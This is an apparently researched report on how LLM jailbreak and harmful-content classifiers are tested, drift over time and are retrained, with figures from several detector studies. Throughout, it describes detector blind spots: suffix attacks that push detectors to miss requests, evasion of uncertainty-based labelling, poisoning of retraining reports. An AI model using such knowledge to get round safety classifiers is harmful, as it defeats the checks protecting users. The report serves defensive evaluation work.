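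Sampling error in a threshold estimated from 200 prompts could plausibly explain rates up to only about 9%. For MTK, calibrating on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower rates than calibrating on Dolly. The main problem was that Dolly's tidy instructions scored lower than the prompts people actually type. MTK and the probe also use Dolly prompts as benign references, which may have widened the gap.

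The curated thresholds also made the detectors look better at catching attacks. On Llama-2, resetting the probe's threshold on real prompts reduced its average recall from 95.4% to 70.5%. The table gives each detector's range across the four models. Recall is averaged over the twelve families, with thresholds set on real prompts. AUROC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign prompt.

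| Detector | False positives on ToxicChat with a 5% Dolly threshold | AUROC | Recall at 5% | Recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% | 0.91 to 0.96 | 55.4% to 74.2% | 12.5% to 36.9% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% | 0.79 to 0.95 | 35.0% to 69.7% | 17.8% to 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% | 0.59 to 0.93 | 8.5% to 52.9% | 0.8% to 26.8% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% | 0.88 to 0.95 | 40.3% to 70.5% | 18.8% to 41.6% |
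| Perplexity | 12.2% to 17.4% | 0.52 to 0.60 | 12.1% to 25.2% | 8.5% to 17.1% |

No internal detector averaged more than 41.6% recall at the 1% limit, although AUROC reached 0.96. The table shouldn't be used to rank the detectors, because Tehabsim and colleagues made their own adaptations of HiddenDetect and, for three of the models, of GradSafe.

### How a detector can rank well and catch almost nothing

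AUROC averages performance over every possible threshold, including those that produce too many false positives for any service to use. If every attack in a family gets the same score and 8% of benign prompts score higher, AUROC is still high, at 0.92. But at a 5% false-positive limit, the threshold lies above all of those attacks, so recall is zero.

Something very close to this happened with a family of attacks that append extra text to a request. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for this family but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at the 5% false-positive limit. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% at an actual false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a recall below 20% on at least one sizeable attack family.

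The 500 published prompts in the suffix family all make the same underlying request, so they are a weak test. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore combined the attack's template and suffixes with 850 different harmful requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, but 99.9% on Mistral. Without the suffix, it caught over 93% on both Llama models, so the suffix was making the detector miss requests it would otherwise have flagged.

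The crude perplexity filter, by contrast, caught the whole published suffix family on three of the four models at the 1% limit, but it did badly on attacks written in fluent language. A developer could benefit from running both kinds of detector, but their false positives would add up.

Changing the threshold could not fix some failures. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.09 for the suffix family, meaning it almost always scored those attacks as safer than ordinary prompts.

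### Changing the reference examples

MTK's scores depend on 1,600 stored examples, half of them malicious. Of the malicious examples, 600 came from one public dataset. To see how much the choice of examples matters, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of those 600 with examples resembling the suffix family. They kept the new examples separate from the test prompts and reset the threshold afterwards.

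| Model | Suffix family, before | Suffix family, after | Other eleven families, before | Other eleven families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

Swapping in ordinary examples from the same dataset left recall on the suffix family at 0.2% on Llama-3, so the improvement there came from the content of the new examples. On Mistral, the replacement did serious damage, and two variants of it also cut average recall on the other families, to 12% and 14%. A developer who adds examples of a new attack and retests only on that attack could miss a large loss elsewhere.

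Results also depend on which examples are drawn. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's references at random and changed nothing else, recall on Mistral for the suffix family ranged from 0% to 100%. MTK's public release specifies one random draw for each model. Compared with about 50 other draws, the released draw had the highest average AUROC for three models and the second highest for the fourth. The researchers don't speculate about why, but results from a single draw may show the best case.

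The models in these tests have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. Larger models and better training data could give much better results. Anthropic's successor probe, for example, missed only about 1.4% of attacks at a stricter threshold, though the attacks were different. But the tests were also lenient, because the attackers used published prompts and didn't try to evade the detectors. Because of the problems with HarmBench's labels, recall here measures the share of attack prompts caught, not harm prevented.

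### A test report that a buyer or auditor could demand

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* asks developers to report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on benign prompts. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* includes a template for developers to fill in. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting recall for each attack family at a stated false-positive limit and, if a detector uses reference examples, testing it with several sets of them.

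Put together with the sampling methods, these suggest a report of about a page. The right-hand column shows what the example service might write.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Policy version, and whether the classifier reads prompts, answers or exchanges | Exchanges, all categories |
| Threshold | Source, date and number of the benign examples | 100,000 random exchanges from last month |
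| False-positive rate | Rate on fresh traffic, with a margin | 0.10% (0.08% to 0.12%) |
| Precision | Estimate, number of human labels, and any model labels used | 8.2%, give or take 1 point; 500 human labels plus model labels |
| Misses in traffic | Estimate for each score band, with an upper limit where reviewers found none | About 80 a day near the threshold; up to 3,000 elsewhere |
| Recall on known attacks | Number caught and tested for each family, at the threshold in use | 60 of 60 in one family, 9 of 50 in another |
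| Independence | How many distinct requests each family contains, and whether any were in the training data | 60 requests, none in training |
| Attackers | Whether they could see the classifier's decisions and try again | Published prompts only |
| Labels | Who made them, and how often they agreed | Two reviewers, kappa 0.79 |

The row on misses will look bad for almost everyone, because few services can label enough of their low-scoring examples to rule out thousands of misses. A vendor may prefer to leave the row out and give a single recall figure from a benchmark. The buyer should then ask how many harmful examples that figure is based on and where they came from.

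A vendor's false-positive rate may not hold for the buyer's users, because it depends heavily on what they type. The buyer can check the rate without the vendor's help by scoring 100,000 of its own exchanges and having someone read the hundred or so that score highest.

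## Keeping a deployed classifier up to date

A test report describes how a classifier performed on traffic from one period. After the test, users and attackers can change their behaviour and the policy's owners can revise the policy, but the classifier stays the same until somebody updates it. How to update it depends on what has changed.

### Four changes that need different repairs

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it receives in use. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of malware detectors, names three kinds: changes in the inputs, in how common each class is, and in what the correct label should be. For a safety classifier, it makes sense to divide changes in the inputs into changes in ordinary users' prompts and changes in attackers' methods.

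Ordinary prompts change when a news event, a product feature or a large new customer brings in new subjects. False positives usually rise first. The developer can use recent traffic to reset the threshold, which costs the example service under $50, and add some of the new false positives to the training data as harmless examples.

The share of traffic that is harmful can change even when the content of harmful and harmless exchanges does not. If harmful traffic at the example service rose from 1,000 exchanges a day to 5,000, the classifier's precision would rise from 8% to 31%. If it fell to 200, precision would fall to 2%. Recall and the false-positive rate would not change in either case, so the classifier would not need retraining.

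New attack methods mostly reduce recall. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's LlamaGuard on 100 harmful requests. LlamaGuard caught 72% of them when they were plainly worded, but 50%, 20% and 12% when they were disguised with three jailbreak methods it had not been trained on. The disguised requests were just as harmful, so a policy owner would have given them the same labels.

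A policy change makes some old labels wrong. Suppose the example service decides to forbid help with online gambling, and that 1 in 2,000 of its million stored training examples is a request for such help, labelled harmless. Those 500 labels would now train the classifier to allow requests that the policy forbids. Adding new examples won't reliably cancel them out, so the service has to relabel the old ones before retraining. Relabelling 500 examples costs only $250, but the service first has to find them, using a similarity search or a model that takes the new policy as input.

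### A self-harm detector outside its training data

Several of these changes can happen at once, and anyone relying on the headline figures may then blame the wrong one. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a self-harm detector that IBM trained on Reddit posts. Posts from a forum about suicide counted as self-harm, and posts from a forum for teenagers counted as harmless. Zhang and Ren then ran the detector on 20,000 user prompts and model answers from the logs of an internal chatbot.

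| Text | Share about self-harm | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts not used in training | About half | 96.0% | 1.8% | 98.1% |
| The same posts, paraphrased by a model | About half | 69.9% | 1.9% | 97.3% |
| Chatbot logs | About 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.4% | 30.2% |
| Chatbot logs, after retraining | About 0.4% | 93.3% | 0.1% | 82.2% |

The detector missed far more self-harm on the logs than on Reddit, with recall falling from 96% to 36%. Its precision also fell, to 30%, and Zhang and Ren call it almost unusable because of false alarms. But its false-positive rate was lower on the logs than on Reddit. Precision fell because self-harm was much rarer in the logs. The published rates imply that only 89 of the 20,000 log items concerned self-harm, and a detector with exactly the Reddit error rates would have had a precision of about 20% on those 20,000 items.

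The paraphrased posts help explain that fall. When a language model rewrote the Reddit test posts, recall dropped by 26 percentage points, although the subject matter and the share of self-harm posts stayed the same. So the detector depended partly on how people on Reddit write. The experiment may overstate the effect of style, because paraphrasing can also remove content. In one published example, the rewritten post omits the writer's statement about feeling alone.

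To repair the detector, the researchers ran it on the logs, had people check what it flagged, and added the false alarms to the training data as a third class, "neutral". They added no new examples of self-harm, yet recall on the logs rose to 93%. This fits Anthropic's experience that harmless contrasting examples can help a classifier catch more harm. The result looks better than it would in use because the new training examples came from the same logs as the test items, and because the researchers kept only items on which all five annotators agreed, which removed the ambiguous ones.

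### Ten months of jailbreaks

Zhang and Ren measured a single shift from one kind of text to another, while *JailbreaksOverTime* tracks gradual change, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted reusable jailbreaks and voted on them. The Berkeley researchers recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site, which gave them 76 distinct jailbreaks. For each day they drew ten at random to imitate novices, who pick jailbreaks in proportion to their total votes, and experienced users, who pick in proportion to how fast the votes are rising. The other 900 jailbreaks are those that remained after the relabelling of JailbreakHub. The researchers added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that came without one, so that a detector couldn't succeed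 by memorising requests.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model as a detector on the first month's labelled data and tested it on the rest. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

They then tried self-training. Each week, the current detector labeled all the new prompts, and the researchers added these to the training set as if every label were correct. They trained a new detector on everything collected so far and used it to label the following week's prompts. For comparison, they retrained weekly with the true labels of all the prompts, which would be far too expensive to collect on real traffic.

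| Detector | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-training cut the miss rate from 4.2% to 0.3% with no new human labels, and training on true labels did no better. These figures are averages over ten runs, and the gap at 0.1% is larger than the variation between runs.

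Self-training worked here because the jailbreaks changed slowly. When a new jailbreak shares much of its wording with older ones, the detector is a little less confident but still labels it correctly. After retraining, it is confident about that jailbreak too, so it can recognise the next one that differs a little more.

### Where self-training fails

If the detector labels a new jailbreak as harmless, retraining on that label teaches it to repeat the mistake. The Berkeley researchers found several conditions under which self-training lost most or all of its benefit.

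A good starting set of labels apparently matters more than frequent retraining. A detector that started with one labelled week instead of a month could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, its recall was 97.3% with self-training, 95.5% with no retraining and 99.8% with retraining on true labels. Self-training less often reduced recall to 95.6% when done monthly and 95.5% at a longer interval, about the same as with no retraining. When the detector started with a full month of labels, monthly self-training did as well as weekly on the final month of data.

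To save computing, the researchers also tried retraining on only the half of each week's data that the detector was least certain about. Recall at 1% false positives fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, about the same as with no retraining. Keeping only the most uncertain tenth reduced it to 96.8%. Uncertain examples are often the best choice in active learning, because a person supplies the right label. In self-training, they are the most likely to be labeled wrongly, and without the easy examples there is little to outweigh the errors.

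The results also depended on the model. A model about a third as large reached 94.6% with its own labels and 99.7% with true ones. When the researchers retrained only the last layer of the larger model, self-training reduced recall from 96.4% to 95.6%, while true labels raised it to 99.9%. The finding that human labels add nothing therefore applies only to the largest and most fully trained of the three detectors. Each figure outside the main comparison comes from a single run, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

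The most serious failure was on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tested the self-trained detector on two families of automatically generated attacks that look nothing like the human-written jailbreaks in the data. Among the prompts that got a harmful answer, it caught 10% of one family and 14% of the other. Another round of self-training would have labelled most of the rest harmless.

### A check on what a prompt does

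All reusable jailbreaks, however they are worded, get a model to answer many kinds of request that it should refuse. The second method in *JailbreaksOverTime* tests for this behaviour directly and needs no training.

1. A moderation classifier reads the model's answers, and only prompts that drew a harmful answer go further.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request that came with it.
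3. The system tries the suspected jailbreak with ten standard requests, each from a different category of harm, on a small test model.
4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system flags the prompt.

Counting different kinds of harm helps rule out false alarms. A long story written to produce one sort of explicit content may keep producing it whatever request the system inserts. All ten answers would then be harmful, but the prompt would score only one because they all contain the same kind of harm.

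On the two unfamiliar families, the check caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers. These percentages are less precise than 2,800 independent test prompts would make them, because the researchers built the prompts from only 32 generated texts for one family and 24 for the other. On the main dataset, the check caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that worked, with 1% false positives, so it was clearly worse than the self-trained detector on familiar attacks. Its accuracy did not decline over the ten months.

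About 57% of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed had produced a harmful answer, and the check also caught three quarters of those. But using the check to automatically correct the detector raised recall only from 99.8% to 99.9%, and raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. Each day at the example service, that would catch roughly one more jailbreak and cause about 10,000 more false alarms. The researchers suggest using the check to show analysts possible new threats, which seems right because one confirmed example can lead to many others.

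This method has its own blind spots. A jailbreak may work on the company's model but fail on the test model, and some jailbreaks are written for one request and don't work with others. The first step also discards any harmful answer that the moderation classifier doesn't recognise, so a technical answer about a pathogen could be lost before the test begins.

### How far the Berkeley result carries

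The way the dataset was built makes slow change likely. Its 3,000 samples are drawn from 76 originals, so each original appears about 40 times on average, with only the request changed. Half of the daily draws follow total votes, which change gradually. The researchers also entered each jailbreak on the day its votes peaked, so the data leave out the early period when only a few people are using a new jailbreak and a real service is least likely to notice it.

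Nobody in the dataset tried to evade the detector, either. The researchers assume that attackers don't know about it or don't adapt to it. They also leave out attacks spread over several turns and jailbreaks made for a single purpose, which could change differently from the attacks they studied. All the data come from 2023, when many users were copying long role-play prompts from websites.

The rarity of harm in real traffic may be an even bigger obstacle. Nearly all of the self-trained detector's positive labels are correct in the benchmark, where one item in six is a jailbreak, but only about 9% would be correct at the example service. Training on those labels would mostly teach the next detector to repeat the false alarms.

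The service could avoid this by having people check the flagged exchanges before retraining. For $500 a week, reviewers could read 1,000 of them and confirm that about 80 are harmful. That is cheap, but the process would then need human labels, and it would supply examples only of the kinds of harm that the detector already catches.

Besides the LlamaGuard test, evidence from a live product now supports the finding that fixed detectors fall behind. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail run by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Between April and June 2026, the guardrail missed 15 new threats that the company decided it had to cover. The paper examines six of them, three new styles of attack and three new harmful subjects. The version deployed in March had F1 scores from 22% to 84% on these six. Low scores are expected on threats chosen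 because they got through, but 15 new threats in two months is a much faster rate of change than in the Berkeley data.

Neither study repeats the experiment of retraining a detector on its own unchecked labels, so that result still depends on the 2023 data. There is also evidence that new attacks can seem like a bigger problem than they are. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) found that nearly every jailbreak technique it tested could be detected by at least one safety filter. However, a developer who ran all the filters would also get all their false positives, and the techniques tested had already been published, so they were not the newest.

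### The longer record in malware detection

Developers of malware detectors have had this problem for much longer and have settled on stricter tests. In these tests, the detector trains only on samples older than the ones it has to judge, and malware makes up a realistic share of the test samples. McFadden and colleagues warn that ignoring either condition can substantially inflate the results. Many tests of jailbreak detectors still mix old and new attacks at random.

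Detectors can become outdated quickly. *DRIFT* (2026) examined three detectors of the domain names that malware generates to contact its operators. Those trained on recent data started with low error rates but got much worse within one or two years, so retraining once a year helped only briefly.

The usual test of Android malware detectors also fixes a labelling budget. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) used 224,965 apps from Google's app store, dated from 2021 to 2024. Each detector trained on the first year of apps, then received labels for 400 new apps every month, normally the ones it was least certain about. Even with these updates, twelve existing detectors had F1 scores between 24% and 44% over the last 30 months.

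Those 400 labels cover about one in twelve of the month's apps, and about a tenth of the apps are malware. The example service handles 300 million exchanges a month, so 400 labels would cover only one in 750,000. They would cost $200 from ordinary reviewers, or about $23,000 from experts at $58 per label. The malware researchers can also get their ground truth from antivirus products, counting an app as malware if at least two products detect it, but no comparable source exists for questions about biology.

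McFadden and colleagues used the same monthly budget to ask whether updating a detector also protects it against deliberate evasion. They trained an attacking program to disguise malware, then tested it for three years against detectors that they kept current in different ways:

| How the researchers updated the detectors | Average F1 over three years | Evasion by an attacker with full access | Evasion by an attacker who sees only verdicts |
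|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| 400 new labels a month | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Training against disguised malware at the start, then no updates | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Training against disguised malware at the start, then 400 labels a month | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Disguised malware included in the monthly updates too | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled the detectors' average F1, but it recovered less than half of what they had lost since their first month, when they averaged about 80%. It did almost nothing against evasion. Worse, when the researchers applied ordinary monthly updates to detectors they had already hardened, the success rate of the attacker with full access rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Accuracy on normal samples improved, so monitoring only that would have missed the problem.

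A safety classifier could lose resistance in the same way. If a developer trains it against jailbreaks once and then retrains it every month on ordinary traffic, jailbreaks make up less and less of what it learns from. Developers can easily copy the remedy in the last row, which is to include attacked examples in every update. That row's very low evasion rates are probably too optimistic, because the attackers did not retrain against the updated detectors.

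Herzog and colleagues tested whether detectors learn from attacks when some of them are among the examples that people label. They disguised all the new malware before each monthly selection, and the results depended heavily on the detector. For one neural network, the evasion rate fell from 100% to 26%, and its F1 was 32%, compared with 44% without attacks. A well-known linear detector still missed all the disguised malware, and its F1 fell to zero. In a second version, the attacker kept changing each sample until the detector was so confident the sample was harmless that it did not select it for labelling. This made little difference to some detectors, but the F1 of one that the researchers had designed fell from 37% to 30%. Labelling only uncertain examples gives attackers a way to avoid the reviewers as well as the detector, which is another reason to label some traffic at random.

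### Warning signs that need no labels

The number of flags is the cheapest signal a developer can use to detect a change before paying for labels. The example service normally flags about 10,900 exchanges a day. If that rises to 20,900, the false-positive rate has probably doubled, but there could also be a wave of harmful requests. A small labelled sample of the flags will distinguish the two, because precision would fall to 4% if the false-positive rate had doubled and rise steeply if harmful requests had increased.

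An attack that the classifier misses can't be detected from the number of flags. Suppose a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, and a new jailbreak adds 500 more that it misses. The number of flags and the precision stay the same, but recall falls from 90% to 60%.

Sangfor therefore also looks for traffic that doesn't resemble the training data, whatever score the guardrail gives it. Ming and colleagues convert each conversation *x* into an embedding and compute a novelty score,

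*s*(*x*) = (1/10) · Σ (1 − cos(*x*, *x*′)),

where the sum covers the ten most similar training examples *x*′, and the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. A conversation counts as novel if its score is higher than 99% of the scores that the training examples get when compared with one another. The system then groups novel conversations and shows a group to people only if it has at least 30 members. They decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what users talk about, or noise.

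Grouping is essential at scale, because even if the example service's traffic looked exactly like its training data, about 100,000 exchanges a day would count as novel. Most new subjects will also be harmless. Sangfor has learned mainly from customers about harmful subjects it didn't cover. For example, a bank noticed requests for help with gambling. Sangfor's staff collect examples of new attack styles from customers, internal tests, research papers and forums rather than relying on automatic detection.

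Novelty detectors can also miss new threats. Yang and colleagues built a guardrail that measures how far a prompt lies from familiar safe and unsafe prompts and starts an update when the distance is large. In their own tests, it recognised 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks. When Ming and colleagues tried it on Sangfor's six threats, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples for four of them. It flagged no examples of the other two, both kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, so it never adapted to them. Ming and colleagues were comparing the guardrail with their own system, but the ordinary form of these messages is a plausible explanation for the failure.

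### An alarm for unfamiliar kinds of attack

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) address the narrower question of whether a series of attack prompts comes from any method the developer already knows. Their alarm reads the guarded model's internal activations and uses conformal prediction, which judges how unusual something is by ranking it among past examples.

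For each known method, the developer sets aside *n* example prompts. When a new prompt arrives, the system measures how far its activations are from the typical activations for that method and computes

*p* = (1 + number of the *n* examples that are at least as far away) / (*n* + 1).

If 4 of 99 examples are at least as far away, *p* is 5/100, or 0.05, and the prompt fits that method poorly. The system converts *p* into evidence against the method, −ln *p*, which is 3.0 here and averages about 1 for prompts that come from the method. For each known method, the system averages this evidence over the last ten prompts, and it keeps the lowest average. The alarm sounds if this lowest average is above a threshold three times in a row. A switch from one known method to another should therefore not set off the alarm for long, because one known method will soon fit the recent prompts again.

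Nobody has to label the incoming prompts, and the developer can choose the threshold using only known attacks. Qian and colleagues tested the alarm on eleven attack methods and four open models, treating each method in turn as the unknown one. Each test was a series of 1,000 prompts that switched to the unknown method halfway through.

| Alarm | New methods detected | False alarms with one known method | False alarms when switching between known methods |
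|---|---|---|---|
| Based on recent prompts | 45.8% | 0 of 1,835 | 0.6% |
| Based on the whole series | 64.8% | 0 of 1,835 | 0.3% |

The false-alarm rates are very low, but even the better version missed about a third of the new methods. Across the eleven methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance to the nearest known method, so the alarm is poor at detecting an attack that looks internally like an old one. This does little harm if the classifier catches the attack anyway, but if it doesn't, neither system will give a warning.

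The researchers also measured the effect of sending every prompt after the alarm to stricter review. When they replayed recorded attacks on an older model, Llama 2, the share of successful attacks intercepted rose from 39.7% to 49.7% with the MTK detector and from 30.4% to 40.0% with Meta's Prompt Guard 2. These gains would hold only if the stricter review stopped every attack sent to it.

The alarm is designed for a series containing only attacks. Harmless exchanges don't come from any known attack method either, and they make up 9,999 in 10,000 exchanges at the example service, so running the alarm on all traffic would set it off constantly. The service could run it on flagged exchanges, or on accounts already under suspicion, to detect changes in attackers' methods, but neither group would include an attack that the classifier missed completely.

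### A retraining schedule and its triggers

No single interval suits every kind of change. Monthly self-training kept up with the slow change in the Berkeley data, yearly retraining was too slow for malware, and Sangfor had to deal with a new threat about every four days. A sensible arrangement is to retrain at regular intervals to deal with gradual change and to act at once when something specific happens. For the example service, it might look like this:

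| When | What the service does | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Counts flags and groups novel exchanges | None |
| Every week | Resets the threshold on recent traffic and estimates precision | About 600 ($300) |
| Every month | Labels a mix of random, uncertain and high-scoring exchanges, then retrains with known attacks included | 2,000 ($1,000) |
| Flags rise and precision falls | Reads the new false alarms and adds them as harmless examples | A few hundred |
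| A group of 30 or more novel exchanges appears | Has a person decide whether the group is harmful | 30 or more |
| Someone reports an attack that got through | Collects examples and starts an update immediately | Depends on the attack |
| The policy changes | Relabels the old examples affected before any retraining | Depends on the rule |
| The company replaces the guarded model | Retrains any classifier that reads its activations, and repeats all the tests | A new test set if answers have changed |

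The regular work would cost about $2,300 a month at ordinary prices. Most of this money is spent on learning how the classifier treats common traffic. The work reveals very little about rare attacks, so reports from customers, red-teamers and other companies are an essential part of the schedule.

Some developers try to avoid retraining by having the guardrail look up stored examples. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers, extracts the prompts, summarises the methods and adds both to its store without human help. This is quicker than training, but the system accepts the datasets' labels, and the Berkeley researchers could use only about a third of the jailbreaks in JailbreakHub. Ming and colleagues add that such systems can store an attack only after encountering it and are weak at recognising variants.

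Every update also needs a test that can stop its release. At Sangfor, a new version must reach an F1 of 95% on the threat that prompted the update, and its F1 on any earlier threat must not fall more than five points below the previous version's. If it scores below 90% on the new threat, the system generates new training data and tries again. After a second failure, people take over, as they did for one of the 15 threats. Each version starts from the same base model and trains on all the examples kept so far, so the company can discard a bad version without affecting later ones.

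Two changes would make this test safer for a public chatbot. The first is to compare each version with the best earlier one. Sangfor compares each version only with the one before, so performance on an old threat could fall by almost five points six times in a row and pass every time, although that didn't happen in the six updates the paper describes. The second is to set a separate limit on false positives in ordinary traffic, because a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of harmless exchanges can still reach an F1 of 95% on a test set that is half harmful.

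## Responding to a new attack from a few examples

A developer may first learn of a new jailbreak from a single prompt that worked. One example is not enough for ordinary retraining, and the attack would keep working until the next monthly update. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed having a language model write many similar attacks from that example, then retraining the classifier on them. Anthropic has since adopted the method.

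### The procedure

1. Confirm the attack by reproducing it and checking that the answer gives real help.
2. Have a language model summarise how the example works and write variants that use the same method for other harmful requests.
3. Mix the variants with benign prompts.
4. Retrain the input classifier on the mixture.
5. Reset the threshold so that the classifier flags no more ordinary prompts than before.
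6. Test the new version on held-out attacks and benign prompts, and on older attack families, because gains on one family can reduce recall on others.
7. Release it.

Even the first step, deciding whether a reported attack is real, can cause disagreement. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but the company said this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Reviewers can raise the score if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

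The variants of a new attack need to cover many different requests so that the classifier learns the attack method rather than the original request. Some of the benign prompts should share the attack's style so that the classifier doesn't block the style itself. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's guardrail at first caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. The company retrained it on generated examples of both kinds, and the false-positive rate on role-play fell to 1.7% with no loss of recall.

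### The 2024 experiment

Peng and colleagues tested the idea on six attack families. Some disguise or encode the request, for example, while one builds up to it over several turns. The guarded models were GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. In front of each was Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that reads the user's prompt. For each family, the researchers supplied one or more successful examples and had Llama 3.1 write about 1,000 variants. They then tested five defences:

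- retraining Llama Guard 2 on the variants
- training a simple classifier on embeddings of the variants
- having a model write text patterns that match the attacks
- showing Llama Guard 2 the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt
- adding a passage to the user's prompt that is meant to neutralise the attack

Retraining worked best. With one example per family, it cut the success rate of new attacks from the same families by 99.6%, and that of altered versions by 93.6%. These are relative reductions, so an attack that had worked half the time would work about 0.2% of the time, or 3.2% if altered. Text patterns cut the success rate on the original families more than fifteenfold, but their effectiveness dropped much more than retraining's on the altered versions.

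With retraining, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average when the researchers generated no variants, and about 1.3% of the time when they generated the full 1,000. In the test without variants, they repeated the one known example until the training set was the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples. Generating more variants also roughly halved the attacks' success rate against the text patterns and the embedding classifier.

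The generator's ability mattered less than the number of variants. Replacing the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) cut the attack success rate against the retrained classifier by about 40%, but the improvement wasn't steady from one model to the next. The other defences hardly benefited from a stronger generator. A developer with limited computing power would probably gain more from generating extra variants with a modest model than from generating a few with the best one.

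Refusals of benign prompts from WildChat rose under all five defences, though only slightly with retraining. This is a fairly easy test, because the retrained classifier had learned from other WildChat prompts and the collection had been filtered to remove inappropriate content. The increase can be larger on harder benign prompts. When Anthropic tried the same method on its own classifiers, false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The company expects that adding more harmless advanced biology to the training data would reduce these false positives.

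### What the experiment took for granted

In the experiment, the defender started with attacks that had already succeeded, whereas a real developer has to find them. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check can recognise harmful answers after the user has received them. But the automatic check in *JailbreaksOverTime* missed many successful prompts from unfamiliar attack families, and a check can't start the procedure if it misses the first successful attack.

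Companies therefore also pay people to report jailbreaks. In 2025 Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field, in this case weapons of mass destruction. It estimated that a good one takes a skilled person about 50 hours, so the top reward comes to about $520 an hour. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for universal biology jailbreaks from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the programme permanent but private. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which helps keep an unfixed attack from spreading but makes it harder for outsiders to check the fix.

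*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can corrupt a classifier by tampering with the reports used to retrain it. Partly for this reason, Sangfor still has people confirm every new threat before an update begins.

Another language model, a version of Llama 3, judged whether attacks succeeded in the 2024 experiment. Like HarmBench's classifier, it may have counted some useless answers as harmful. Because the same model judged all five defences, its mistakes matter less for comparing them than for estimating how much harm retraining would prevent.

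The researchers also chose the altered versions in advance, for example by replacing one encoding with another. Real attackers can see that their prompt has stopped working and keep changing it. Suppose altered versions of an attack used to succeed 20% of the time, and retraining cuts this by 93.6%, to 1.3%. An attacker would then need about 78 attempts per success instead of 5. Someone with an automated tool could easily make that many, and the prompt that finally works may keep working until the next update. But the failed attempts would give a misuse monitor dozens of chances to notice the account.

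Automated searches of this kind already exist. US and UK government testers built a system that turned a weak jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards into an effective universal one. Anthropic then used that jailbreak to improve the safeguards. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works may design attacks to evade it.

### What a delay costs

If a new jailbreak succeeds λ times a day, each success does an average harm of *h*, and the patch arrives *T* days after the first success, the expected harm before the patch is

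λ · *T* · *h*.

The delay, *T*, includes the time to notice the attack, confirm it, retrain the classifier, test it and release it. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 20 times a day at the example service, which takes five days to notice it and one more to release a patch. By then, the attack will have succeeded 120 times. Releasing the patch in an hour instead of a day would prevent about 19 of those successes, while noticing the attack two days earlier would prevent 40. If everyone then switches to altered versions of the attack and the patch stops 93.6% of the attempts that would have worked, about 38 more will succeed over the next month.

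A service can probably tolerate some successful jailbreaks before it patches the weakness if they produce insults or explicit stories, because each success does limited harm and the patch prevents most of the later ones. It can't rely on patching afterward if one success is enough to cause a disaster, because a patch can't take back an answer that someone has already received.

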